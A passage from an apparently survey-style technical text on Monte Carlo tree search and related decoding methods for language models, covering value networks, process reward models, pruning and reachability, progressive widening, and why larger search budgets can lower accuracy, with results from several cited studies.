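Here s′ is the prefix after adding token a to s, V(s′) is the average value found below it, and γ is a discount factor. The term r(s, a) is −β log(P(a | s) / P₀(a | s)), where P is the trained model, P₀ is the original one and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the last token, r also includes the final reward.

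The second change is that an untried token starts with its parent's value instead of zero. A PPO value network can predict values in the tens. Suppose the first token tried gets a Q of 10, and an untried token has a prior of 0.1. With c = 8, as in the experiments, the untried token's bonus is 0.8 × √N after N simulations. If its Q starts at zero, it needs more than 156 simulations to catch up, but the search ran at most 50 per token. If its Q also starts near 10, the choice between the two tokens depends on their bonuses.

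The largest gains came in steering the sentiment of text. GPT-2 large had to continue a negative passage with up to 20 tokens of positive text. Ordinary sampling from the PPO-trained model succeeded in 52.4 percent of cases, and PPO-MCTS in 86.7 percent. When the estimated values of untried tokens started at zero, success fell to 78.8 percent and the outputs became much more repetitive. When the task was to continue a positive passage with negative text, the search raised success from 65.3 to 91.1 percent.

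The comparison with best-of-N sampling depends on which model selects the final sample. When the value network chose among 50 samples, the success rate was 51.5 percent, no better than with a single sample. When the sentiment classifier chose, it was 72.2 percent. That was still more than 14 points below the search, even though the same classifier had supplied the rewards for PPO and also defined success. The classifier is designed for finished texts and is poorly suited to unfinished ones. When it replaced the value network inside the tree, the success rate fell to 81.0 percent and the text was less fluent.

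Training with ten times as many PPO steps was a stronger alternative to the search. It brought ordinary sampling to 86.3 percent, although the text was less fluent than the search's. Human judges found the search's positive text closer to the requested sentiment in 49 percent of comparisons, against 27 percent for ordinary samples, but they more often found the ordinary samples on topic (44 percent against 37).

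Three other tasks showed smaller effects:

- In toxicity reduction, the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations fell from 0.188 to 0.124. Best-of-20, with the value network choosing, reached 0.178.
- In writing background facts to help a second model answer common-sense questions, that model's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 59.1 percent.
- For a chatbot based on LLaMA 7B, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and human judges preferred the search's replies by 5 percentage points.

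Each simulation runs both the language model and the value network, so with S simulations per token, PPO-MCTS is roughly 2S times slower than ordinary sampling. This makes it about 100 times slower in the sentiment task, though reusing part of the tree from one token to the next reduces the slowdown.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A value network predicts the likely result, while a process reward model scores whether a step is sound in itself, so the two can disagree. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step "4 + 6 = 10" is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 10, 1 and 1 makes 24. A process reward model that checks the arithmetic should give the step a high score, and an accurate value network should give it zero.

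A process reward model gives a reward at every step, but each reward takes one model run. Training the model requires labels for individual steps, which are harder to get than labels for final answers. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have produced such labels and what the resulting scores mean. In ReST-MCTS*, step k of a correct solution with K steps gets the label k/K, so the third of four steps gets 0.75. This label measures progress, not the chance of success, so a correct first step gets 0.5 in a two-step solution and 0.1 in a ten-step one.

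Some systems combine several scorers. According to Wei and colleagues, AlphaLLM adds weighted scores from a value network, a process reward model and a model that scores finished answers. The process reward model can catch a false step immediately, and the value network can give a low score to a correct step that doesn't help reach an answer. But all three are trained models, and process reward models in particular have proved unreliable in practice.

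### Asking the language model to judge its own text

A program can also prompt the language model to score its own work. This needs no training, but the model has to process the prefix again and often write out a judgement. In one system, MCTSr, the model rates each complete answer several times on a scale from −100 to 100. The program then takes the midpoint between the lowest rating and the average, so one low rating pulls the score down. Repeating the rating reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

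Feng and colleagues compared prompted judgements with their trained value network. In each test, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B proposed the steps, and a breadth-first search kept the most promising ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Source of the score | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search (greedy decoding) | 41.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8 | 21.0 |
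| Trained value network | 52.5 | 64.8 |

Searching with Llama 2 as the judge was worse than not searching. GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, also did much worse than a 7-billion-parameter network trained for the task. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones are better judges.

It also helps to ask the language model a narrower question. In AdverMCTS, the model is asked which of several conflicting outputs is right for a particular input. On TACO, a set of competition problems, 80 percent of the tests it labelled were valid. Only 38 percent were valid when the output was chosen by a vote among the programs, because most of the programs often made the same mistake.

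### Passing back the average or the maximum

The choice between passing back the average score and the maximum matters wherever the scores come from. Suppose ten rollouts begin with a simple algorithm, and each passes six of ten tests. Another ten begin with a cleverer algorithm that is harder to write, and nine of them crash while one passes every test.

| First choice | Scores of ten rollouts | Average | Maximum |
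|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | 0.6 in all ten | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clever algorithm | 1.0 once, 0 nine times | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The average favours the simple algorithm, although the search has already found a program that passes every test by the other route. In Go, the average would be safer, because a move that wins one random game in ten may have won through a blunder that a good opponent wouldn't make. Generating text involves no opponent or chance moves, so the search can reproduce the one excellent completion exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the maximum score instead of the average in their search for computer programs.

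The argument holds only if the program keeps that completion. If it commits to the first token and then lets the model rewrite the rest, nine out of ten attempts at the clever algorithm will crash, so the average is the better forecast.

Scoring a branch by its highest-scoring completion also depends on accurate scores. Suppose every completion is really worth 0.5, but a learned scorer makes normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of four scores will be about 0.60 on average, and the highest of a hundred about 0.75, while the mean score stays near 0.5 in both cases. A branch scored by its highest completion therefore looks better simply because the search has visited it more often, and the search then visits it even more.

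Some systems use a compromise between these rules. Wei and colleagues report that MCTSr updates an answer's score to the midpoint between its current score and the best score among its revisions. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the rules on Llama 3 8B (a 2024 model), with a separate reward model scoring the final texts. In sentiment steering, the maximum scored 4.80, a mixture of maximum and average 4.66, and the average 3.29. In summarization, the respective scores were 2.18, 1.85 and 1.46. The ranking was the same for GPT-2 XL on both tasks.

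### Borrowing a score from smaller models

Ding and colleagues get their score without training a value network. They take two versions of a small language model, one tuned to human preferences and one not, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the prefix:

score(s) = log P_tuned(s) − log P_untuned(s)

If the tuned model gives a prefix four times the probability that the untuned one does, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The probability of a prefix is a product over its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token, which makes it a dense reward. Computing it takes only two runs of a small model. The score then guides the search through text that the large model proposes.

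In one experiment, two versions of GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, guided models with up to 8 billion. Llama 3 8B's summarization score rose from 1.89 to 2.19. For instruction following, a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models guided eight larger models, and two reward models scored the results. The search beat best-of-N sampling in all 16 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. It lost to a beam search guided by the same small pair in four of the 16, all with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

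The guide can be weaker than the model it guides. One judge gave the tuned 1-billion-parameter model 0.64 and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1.45, and the search raised the larger model to 1.51. But the guide's score measures only what preference tuning changed in the small model, so it can detect a helpful tone more easily than a correct proof that the small model could not follow.

### Building the scorer into the model

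A separate scorer uses memory and must exchange data with the language model. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, put the scorer inside the language model. They added a narrow second channel to every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, so one run computes both the next-token probabilities and a predicted reward. The channel has about 36 million parameters, less than half a percent of the model's size.

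To train it, they had the model write five answers to each prompt, and an outside reward model picked the best and the worst. Training then raised the average prediction along the best answer relative to the average along the worst. These labels are coarse, because a losing answer may start well and go wrong only at the end, but training still pushes down the scores of its early prefixes.

The search is simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. It expands every branch to a fixed depth, passes back the highest score and commits to the best first step. In the main experiments, it looked two steps ahead, with two options per step and ten tokens in each, so it compared four paths. The branches can run in parallel, so with enough hardware, a search over 64 paths with four options per step should take about three times as long as greedy decoding.

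On three sets of general instructions, the search had a win rate of 79.7 percent against greedy decoding, counting ties as half a win. Preference tuning without search did slightly better, at 82.6 percent, and the two together reached 89.4 percent. When the search and greedy decoding both used the tuned model, the search had a win rate of 74.3 percent.

The reward model that decided these wins had also labelled the training data. The results therefore show that the built-in scorer learned to predict that model's scores, which human readers might disagree with. Zhang, Hong and Yu also left out best-of-N sampling, because it can't show the user any text until every sample is complete. Looking further ahead improved the results, but considering more options at each step could make them worse, which they attributed to errors in the predicted rewards.

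## Why does pruning unlikely tokens throw away correct answers?

Searches usually discard most of the tree before they score anything, typically by keeping only a few likely tokens at each node. If every correct answer needs a discarded token, the search can't find one, however good the scorer is or however many simulations it runs. A tree has reachability if it still contains at least one correct completion, and most kinds of pruning put this at risk.

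### Why searches prune

One run of the language model gives the priors of all possible next tokens, but scoring the resulting prefixes takes much longer. For a node with 50 possible next tokens, Feng and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds to compute the priors and 2.02 seconds to score the 50 new prefixes with a separate value network. At that rate, a node with all 32,000 tokens of Llama 2's vocabulary would take more than 21 minutes. When the value network shared computation with the language model, the scoring time fell to 0.074 seconds, but the full vocabulary would still take about 47 seconds per node.

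With PUCT, the program can avoid this by waiting to score a prefix until the search first visits it. Listing every token then uses only memory, and *To Beam Or Not To Beam* searched the whole vocabulary. But Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144 tokens, so 500 expanded nodes would have 131 million children, and 500 simulations could visit at most 500 of them. Most designers therefore drop the unlikely tokens.

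### What each kind of pruning removes

| Cut | What stays in the tree | When it removes a needed branch |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable next tokens | At least k other tokens are more probable |
| Nucleus | The most probable tokens, up to a total such as 0.95 | More probable tokens already reach the total |
| Sampled children | Up to w continuations drawn at random | None of the w draws produces it |
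| Depth cap | Text up to a fixed length | The answer needs more steps |
| Beam | The K best prefixes in the whole tree | K other prefixes rank higher at some step |
| Score threshold | Prefixes with a high enough early score | The scorer underrates a good start |

Top-k pruning keeps the k most likely tokens at every step. With k = 3, it keeps two useless tokens where only one makes sense, and drops 47 good ones where the text could continue with any of 50 names. Nucleus pruning with a cut-off of 0.95 keeps only one token wherever the model gives that token a probability of 0.95 or more, so it discards the correct token if the likely one is wrong.

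A search over sentences samples each node's children, so whether it loses a correct continuation is random. A continuation with probability q is missing from all w draws with probability (1 − q)^w. If q = 0.1, it is missing 53 percent of the time with 6 draws, 12 percent with 20 and 0.5 percent with 50.

A generous depth cap does little harm. For the school mathematics problems, Feng and colleagues set the cap at about the 99th percentile of sampled answer lengths. It still does the most harm on problems that need unusually long solutions.

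Beam search keeps only K prefixes at each step, chosen from the whole tree. Slight variations on one opening can fill all K places, so the search drops every other approach.

Pruning by a score threshold depends on the scorer being right early on. Feng and colleagues tried a depth-first search that dropped every branch below a fixed predicted value, on a scale from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a correct one. A threshold of 0, which removes any prefix with a predicted chance of success below 50%, could lower accuracy considerably. They switched to dropping a fixed share of the lowest-valued branches at each node, which always leaves some branches to search.

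### How small losses add up

A particular correct answer stays in the tree only if every one of its tokens survives. Let r be the probability that a cut keeps the next needed token, given that the earlier ones have survived. If r is the same at every step, an answer of T tokens survives with probability

r × r × … × r = r^T

| r | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
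| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A cut that keeps the needed token 99 times in 100 removes a particular 200-token answer 87 percent of the time. To keep such an answer with probability 0.9, the cut can miss only about one needed token in 1,900. A tree of sentences needs fewer cuts per answer. With eight steps, each keeping the needed sentence with probability r = 0.9, an answer survives 43 percent of the time.

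These values of r are illustrative, since the real value depends on the model, the task and the cut. The formula is also too pessimistic about the search as a whole, for two reasons.

A problem usually has many correct answers, and the search needs only one. If a cut removes "therefore", an answer that uses "so" works just as well. Suppose there are 20 correct answers, each with a 13 percent chance of surviving. At least one would survive 94 percent of the time if their chances were independent, but they aren't, because answers share prefixes. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, every correct answer begins with C, the least likely token, so a top-2 cut at the root removes all of them.

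Misses also cluster at a minority of tokens. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models generate about 80 percent of the tokens in a worked solution with high confidence, while the other 20 percent are forks that determine where the reasoning goes. Clustering alone does not make an answer more likely to survive. If all the risk in a 200-token answer falls on 40 forks, with r = 0.95 at each fork and 1 elsewhere, the average r is still 0.99 and the answer still survives only 13 percent of the time.

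Clustering by problem makes a much bigger difference. Suppose r is 1 on nine problems in ten and 0.9 on the tenth. The average is still 0.99, but about 90 percent of the 200-token answers survive instead of 13 percent. Almost all the losses are then on problems where the model's probabilities are misleading, which are the problems where a search can help most.

### Pruning that loses nothing

Chess programs can prune heavily without this risk because their standard method, alpha–beta pruning, removes a branch only after proving that it cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw, then considers another move and finds that Black has a winning reply. The program can skip Black's other replies, because the winning one already makes the move worse than a draw. The program still chooses a move as good as a full search to the same depth would find. With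 36 moves per position and a depth of four, a full search evaluates about 1.7 million final positions, while alpha–beta pruning needs about 2,600 if it considers the best moves first.

The proof assumes an opponent who will choose the reply that is worst for White. A text generator has no opponent, so one bad continuation is only weak evidence against a prefix. Removing a prefix safely requires an upper limit on the scores of all its continuations, and that limit must be no higher than the best score already found.

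Such a limit does exist if the aim is to find the most probable text. A prefix only becomes less probable as it grows, so a program can discard any prefix that is already less probable than the best finished output. In the shop example, "$100" has probability 0.40, and each complete worked answer has probability 0.06. The program can therefore prune all the worked answers with a guarantee that none of them is the most probable text, but it ends up with the wrong price. If the aim is a correct answer, most tasks offer no such limit until the answer is finished, although exact validity checks can prove that some prefixes have no valid completion. Top-k, nucleus and the other cuts in the table are heuristics that usually remove bad branches but can't guarantee that a removed branch is bad.

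### How a low prior differs from pruning

Under PUCT, a token with a low prior has to wait, but it stays in the tree. If the other tokens have an average score higher by g, an untried token with prior P catches up after roughly

N = (g / (c · P))²

simulations at that node. With c = 1 and g = 0.2, a prior of 0.01 means a wait of 400 simulations, and halving the prior makes the wait four times longer. The real wait is somewhat longer still because the other tokens have exploration bonuses too.

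The delay compounds when a correct answer needs several unlikely tokens. Suppose it needs two in a row, each with a prior of 0.01, and every rollout scores 0 until both are in place. The search needs about 100 visits to the first token before it tries the second. Because each of those visits scores 0, the search rarely returns to the first token, and it needs about four million simulations from the root in total. With a budget of a few hundred simulations, it does no better than a search that prunes these tokens.

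A designer can make the search reach an unlikely token sooner by increasing the budget, c or the temperature on the priors, but none of these changes can restore a token that top-k has removed.

### Does search lose more than sampling?

Albinhassan and colleagues argue that a search without validity rules has to prune tokens and may lose the solution as a result. But samplers often prune too. Albinhassan and colleagues' own best-of-N baseline drew each token from the 50 most probable. A cut-off at 50 is looser than one at 3, but it still makes some correct answers impossible to generate. When Zhang and colleagues limited both methods to three tokens per step and compared them at a hundred programs each, sampling still had slightly higher coverage than tree search.

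The more serious handicap is that the search keeps reusing the same narrow tree. Suppose a solution needs a first sentence that the model writes with probability 0.1. A tree with six sampled children contains that sentence 47 percent of the time, and extra simulations cannot change this. With 50 independent samples, at least one begins with the sentence 99.5 percent of the time. On average, only five of the 50 do, so sampling gets few attempts at the rest of the solution, whereas a tree that contains the sentence can spend most of its budget there.

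Feng and colleagues measured the effect of the narrow tree on its own. They sampled ten answers from a fixed tree, following the language model's probabilities, and ten without a tree. In both cases, the same trained scorer weighted a vote among the ten answers. The table shows the percentage of problems Llama 2 7B solved, with the maximum number of children per node in brackets.

| Task | Narrow tree | Medium tree | Wide tree | No tree |
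|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 38.8 (6) | 48.3 (20) | 48.3 (50) | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 52.4 (3) | 54.6 (6) | 54.5 (10) | 56.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 91.9 (3) | 98.2 (6) | 99.1 (10) | 98.0 |

On the two mathematical tasks, every tree did worse than free sampling. The gap was 14 points for the narrowest tree in the Game of 24 and about two points for the wider trees in GSM8K. Game of 24 results varied by several points between runs, so the gap for the wider trees in that task is uncertain. Free sampling also generated more text, because answers in a tree share sentences. On PrOntoQA's logic problems, six children per node were already enough.

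A search over a narrow tree can still beat free sampling if the search is good. In the Game of 24, the restarting search with 50 children per node solved 80.7 percent of problems, far more than free sampling, because the value network guided it towards the useful first steps. On GSM8K, however, free sampling solved 56.4 percent of problems, and no tree search in these experiments matched that.

### Adding branches as the search goes on

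The most direct remedy is a wider tree. This helped a great deal in the Game of 24, but it requires more computation at every node. On GSM8K, raising the limit from 6 children per node to 10 lowered the restarting search's accuracy from 47.8 to 45.9 percent. The wider search more often reached its limit of 51,200 tokens before finishing an answer.

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with fixing the number of children per node. The search can get stuck with no good continuation if the number is too small, and it wastes computation on the easy parts of the text if the number is too large.

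Progressive widening avoids choosing a fixed number. Each node starts with very few children and gets more as the search returns to it. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to actions such as steering angles that vary continuously, traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Coulom, where the number of children grew with the logarithm of the visits. A later version uses a power of the visits:

m = C · n^α

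Here n is the number of visits to the node, m is the number of children it may have, and C and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, a node may have 2 children after 4 visits, 10 after 100 and 100 after 10,000. The tree becomes wide only in its promising parts.

Every token can now enter the tree eventually, as long as the program adds tokens in order of their priors or samples them without a cut-off, but this can take a long time. With the same constants, the hundredth most probable token needs almost 10,000 visits to its parent, and nodes deep in the tree rarely get that many.

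Recent systems still use the method. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, present AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer-checked proofs. It samples six proof steps at a time, and its widening rule has C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. With these settings, C · n^α reaches 1 only after about 2,150 visits, so extra steps go to nodes the search has already visited many times. *VisInteract* (2026), a system that turns vague requests into charts, combines the formula with a hard upper limit on the number of children. The limit reduces computation, but once a node reaches it, the search can no longer add any continuation that is still missing.

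Adding children based on visit counts doesn't account for how well the existing children are doing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead give every node an extra child called "widen", with a fixed value of 0. When the search selects it, the language model generates another continuation. Real children score 1 if a program verifier accepts the text so far and −1 if it finds an error, so a node whose children mostly fail soon gets new ones. The "widen" child has a smaller exploration bonus than the others, so the search goes deeper before adding more children.

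The experiment used a 34-billion-parameter code model from 2023 on 15 tasks that each required a program and a proof that it was correct. With 5,000 tokens per attempt, the widening search succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than sampling whole programs. Tree search with exactly three children per node came second. Part of the gain came from the verifier, which checked unfinished programs only in the widening search, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of widening.

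*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole answers. At every node, the program can generate a new answer or revise an existing one. It draws a plausible score for each option from a distribution fitted to the results so far, and takes the option with the highest draw. On competition programming problems, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 (both from 2024), this solved more problems at the largest budgets than independent sampling or a standard tree search that generated five children per expansion. With DeepSeek-V3, the advantage appeared only after about 64 answers. A fixed number of children limits the search most when there is budget left to generate more. But the new method also chose between branches differently, which may explain some of the gain.

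### Drawing different children

Another way to recover a missing branch is to build a new tree for each search. If a tree with six children at a node has a 0.53 probability of missing a step of probability 0.1, three fresh trees all miss it with probability 0.15. A single tree with 18 children at that node would have the same probability of missing it. Feng and colleagues found that fresh trees gave better results than repeated searches of one tree when they combined several answers, although the computation increases in proportion to the number of trees.

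Sampling without replacement gets more variety from the same number of children. With the priors 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 from the earlier example, six ordinary draws include C only 26 percent of the time, and most of them repeat A. If the program excludes tokens it has already drawn, three draws always include all three. The same method works for whole sentences. The program records the probability of each sentence it has drawn and subtracts it from the branches leading to it, so the model cannot produce that sentence again. This removes duplicates but not paraphrases, so a node's six children can still all be wordings of one bad idea.

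A sampler can also draw a small share of its texts without a cut-off. *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* does this during training, where the method needs every useful text to have some chance of appearing. One text in ten comes from the model's full distribution and the other nine from a strict nucleus. An answer with probability p under the model therefore still appears with probability at least p/10, even if the nucleus excludes it.

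### Branching where the model is uncertain

If only some tokens are real forks, a program can save its branches for them. Entropy-Tree, the method of Wei and colleagues, finds forks by computing the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when several are about equally likely. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.15, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. The method branches only where entropy is above the 80th percentile. A second test uses the model's attention weights to skip places where the uncertainty is only over a minor word such as "the". At each remaining fork, the method continues with the few most probable tokens. Everywhere else it samples as usual, and it stops branching once the tree has 20 leaves.

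Entropy-Tree has no reward or value network, so it is not Monte Carlo tree search, but it tests whether the placement of branches matters on its own. Wei and colleagues compared the coverage of 20 answers from the tree and 20 independent samples. They used three Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The tree had higher coverage in 15 of the 21 comparisons, equal coverage in four and lower coverage in two. On MATH-500, the tree needed 13 leaves to match 20 independent samples with the 7-billion-parameter model, but with the 14-billion-parameter model its coverage was 85.6 percent, against 88.4 percent for independent samples.

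The largest gain, from 23.3 to 36.7 percent on the AIME 2025 competition, is four more problems out of 30. Two of the seven sets come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test, where more varied guesses raise coverage even if the reasoning is no better. The clearest evidence for the method is a control experiment on MATH-500, in which branching at random places did significantly worse than branching equally often where entropy was high.

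Entropy-Tree uses its branches more efficiently, but it can still leave correct answers unreachable because it keeps only the top few tokens at a fork. Where the model is confident and wrong, the entropy is low, so the method does not branch and finds the correct token only if it happens to sample it.

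## Why can a larger search budget lower accuracy?

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that running more simulations can make a tree search less accurate, even though it gives the search more evidence. They extended the experiments of Feng and colleagues to larger budgets, with the same kind of PUCT search, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (a 2023 model) and a value network. Between a medium and a large budget, accuracy fell from 56.7 to 53.6 percent on GSM8K and from 84.3 to 82.9 percent in the Game of 24.

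Each figure is an average over several search settings. Accuracy on the Game of 24 fell by barely more than the spread between settings, which was about one point, but the fall on GSM8K is clear. A larger budget meant a wider tree, a deeper tree and more simulations, so these averages can't show which of the three changes lowered accuracy.

### Too many visits to too few sentences

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers, in which each action was a sentence. The search had spent most of its visits on a few of the possible next sentences, and this imbalance grew with the budget. Because the search chooses a sentence based on visit counts, it passed over alternatives it had hardly tried, which might have been better.

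PUCT is meant to favour the branches that do well, so a concentration of visits is not a fault in itself. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the most visited token was the wrong one after 50 simulations, but further simulations were able to correct this because every rollout returned a true score. A value network returns predictions instead, and if it overrates a whole group of similar prefixes, extra visits to them only repeat the error. This may be why more simulations didn't correct the imbalance here.

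### How ReSCALE divides the simulations

Ugadiarov and colleagues kept the language model and the value network but changed how the search chooses between sentences. Their method, ReSCALE, adapts a later variant of AlphaZero. At the root of the tree, it draws a set of candidate sentences and then eliminates them in rounds until one is left.

The draw uses Gumbel noise, a random number computed as g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. Each sentence a gets the score

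g(a) + log P(a)

and the M sentences with the highest scores become the candidates. This has the same effect as drawing M sentences from the prior without replacement, so no candidate appears twice.

The tournament is called Sequential Halving. The program splits the simulations evenly between rounds, then splits each round's share evenly between the surviving candidates. After each round, it drops the lower-scoring half. Ugadiarov and colleagues illustrate this with 8 candidates and 24 simulations, which gives three rounds of 8 simulations.

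| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Candidates dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The winner and the runner-up each receive seven simulations in total. The two candidates dropped in the second round receive three each, and the four dropped in the first round receive one each. No candidate can receive most of the budget before the search has tried the others. The program then adds the winning sentence to the text and starts again from the new prefix.

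To rank the candidates after a round, the program adds a term for their estimated value to the first score:

g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + n) · v(a)

Here v(a) is the average value found below the sentence, and n is the number of visits to the most visited candidate. Because the multiplier is large, the prior mostly determines which candidates enter the tournament, and the values determine which one wins. After the first round, a lead of 0.06 in estimated value adds about 3.1 to a candidate's score, which more than offsets the 2.6 it loses if its prior is 14 times smaller.

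Halving tests branches before discarding any, whereas top-k discards them on the prior alone. But the first test is weak. Suppose one candidate's true value is 0.1 higher than that of each of its seven rivals, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If candidates were ranked on these estimates alone, without the added noise or the priors, the best one would land in the bottom half after a single simulation each about 18 percent of the time. Since the program commits to the winner, it can't return to a sentence it dropped.

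ReSCALE uses a tournament only at the root. Below it, ReSCALE computes a target share of visits for each sentence from the prior and the estimated value, then visits the sentence furthest below its target. For a sentence it has not visited yet, it mixes the value network's prediction with the average value of the visited siblings. The average counts for more as the siblings get more visits, so one prediction that is too high can't lead to many visits.

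### What the new selection rule gained

The table shows the average accuracy in percent at each budget.

| Task | Tokens per problem | PUCT search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game of 24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game of 24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

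ReSCALE's accuracy rises with every increase in the budget, but the last increase on GSM8K adds half a percentage point while more than doubling the number of tokens. At the smallest budget, PUCT was more accurate than ReSCALE on both GSM8K and the Game of 24. Best-of-N sampling, with the same value network choosing among 32 samples, reached 53.4 percent on GSM8K and 54.1 percent in the Game of 24. Even the smallest searches had a higher average accuracy on both tasks, but best-of-N used only about 3,500 and 2,500 tokens, so comparing it with the largest searches does not hold token use equal.

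A well-chosen small search did about as well as a large one. In the Game of 24, the best PUCT setting solved 86.7 percent of the problems with at most 2,000 tokens, and no ReSCALE setting beat that at any budget. On GSM8K, the best small PUCT setting reached 58.8 percent, slightly above ReSCALE's average at the large budget. Picking the best of several settings favors lucky results, so these figures overstate the performance of both methods. They still suggest that ReSCALE's main benefit is to keep a large budget from lowering accuracy.

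The clearest evidence that the selection rule matters comes from an ablation in which Ugadiarov and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. They fixed the search at 50 simulations, with up to 24 sentences per node and a depth of up to 16. The full method solved 60.1 percent of the GSM8K problems. Restoring PUCT at the root in place of Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The size of the tree was the same in all three versions, so it can't explain these differences.

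### Exploring too evenly can also do harm

Ugadiarov and colleagues compare their finding to lookahead pathology, in which a program makes worse decisions when it searches more. Researchers first noticed it in the 1980s in minimax search, the traditional method of chess programs. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) that it can also occur in Monte Carlo tree search. They used artificial two-player games in which every position is either won or lost.

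In the harshest of these games, a player in a won position has exactly one move that keeps the win. Suppose every position offers two moves. A good move leads to a won position and a bad move to a lost one. One move later, all the positions that follow the good move are won, but so are half of those that follow the bad one, because the opponent can also blunder. The gap between the two shares of won positions keeps halving with each further move, and five moves after the original choice it is about 3 percentage points.

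A search that explores too evenly visits all these positions and averages their values. Once it has visited every position up to nine moves later, the averages for the good and the bad move differ by only about one percentage point, so its choice can depend on which positions it happens to visit next. The difference would have been clear in a much smaller search. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even if the program evaluates every position perfectly, provided the exploration constant is large enough.

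They also ran the search on 500 games for each combination of settings, using 10 to 100,000 simulations. In the harshest games, more search led to worse decisions with every exploration constant they tried. When only half of the wrong moves lost the game, the effect almost disappeared.

Here the search spreads its visits too thinly, which is nearly the opposite of the cause that Ugadiarov and colleagues describe. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to text generation, which has no opponent. But averaging can hide a good completion among many bad ones in text too, so simply raising the constant c in PUCT is not a safe fix for a search that concentrates too much. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting performance against budget for each application before relying on a larger search.

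### A larger search finds more of the scorer's mistakes

If the scorer is imperfect, a search with more candidates is more likely to find a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates. Suppose 30 percent of candidates are correct and score 0.8, 69 percent are wrong and score 0.3, and 1 percent are wrong but score 0.95. A program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate is right 30 percent of the time with one candidate and 88 percent with ten. Its accuracy then falls to 61 percent with 50 candidates and 37 percent with 100, because a sample that large usually contains an overrated answer.

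Best-of-N sampling with the same scorer also has this problem, but tree search is more exposed to it because it uses the scorer at every step and on unfinished text. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that a process reward model was less reliable on unfinished text.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect with a beam search over solution steps, using Mistral 7B (2023) and DeepSeekMath 7B (2024). They compared the search's coverage with that of independent samples. On GSM8K, with a process reward model as the scorer, the search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, with a value network as the scorer, sampling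 overtook the search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The comparison counts only finished solutions. The search wrote eight candidates for each partial solution it kept, so it generated more text than sampling and still did worse. Its coverage rose with the number of solutions, but more slowly than sampling's. Coverage sometimes fell when Yu and colleagues kept the number of solutions at eight and gave the search more candidates to choose from at each step.

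To find the cause, they completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion was correct. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the search had generated at least one promising partial solution but later dropped all of them. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, made the selection step more accurate in every setting, by 1.6 to 11.8 points.

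Monte Carlo tree search should be less prone to this than beam search, because it can return to a branch it passed over earlier. But as the budget grows, it also finds more prefixes that the scorer overrates.

### Paying several times for the same step

Even without exact duplicates, a tree can contain the same step in different words. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) give the example of "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*. If four of a node's six children express one idea and all six look equally good, that idea gets two thirds of the simulations.

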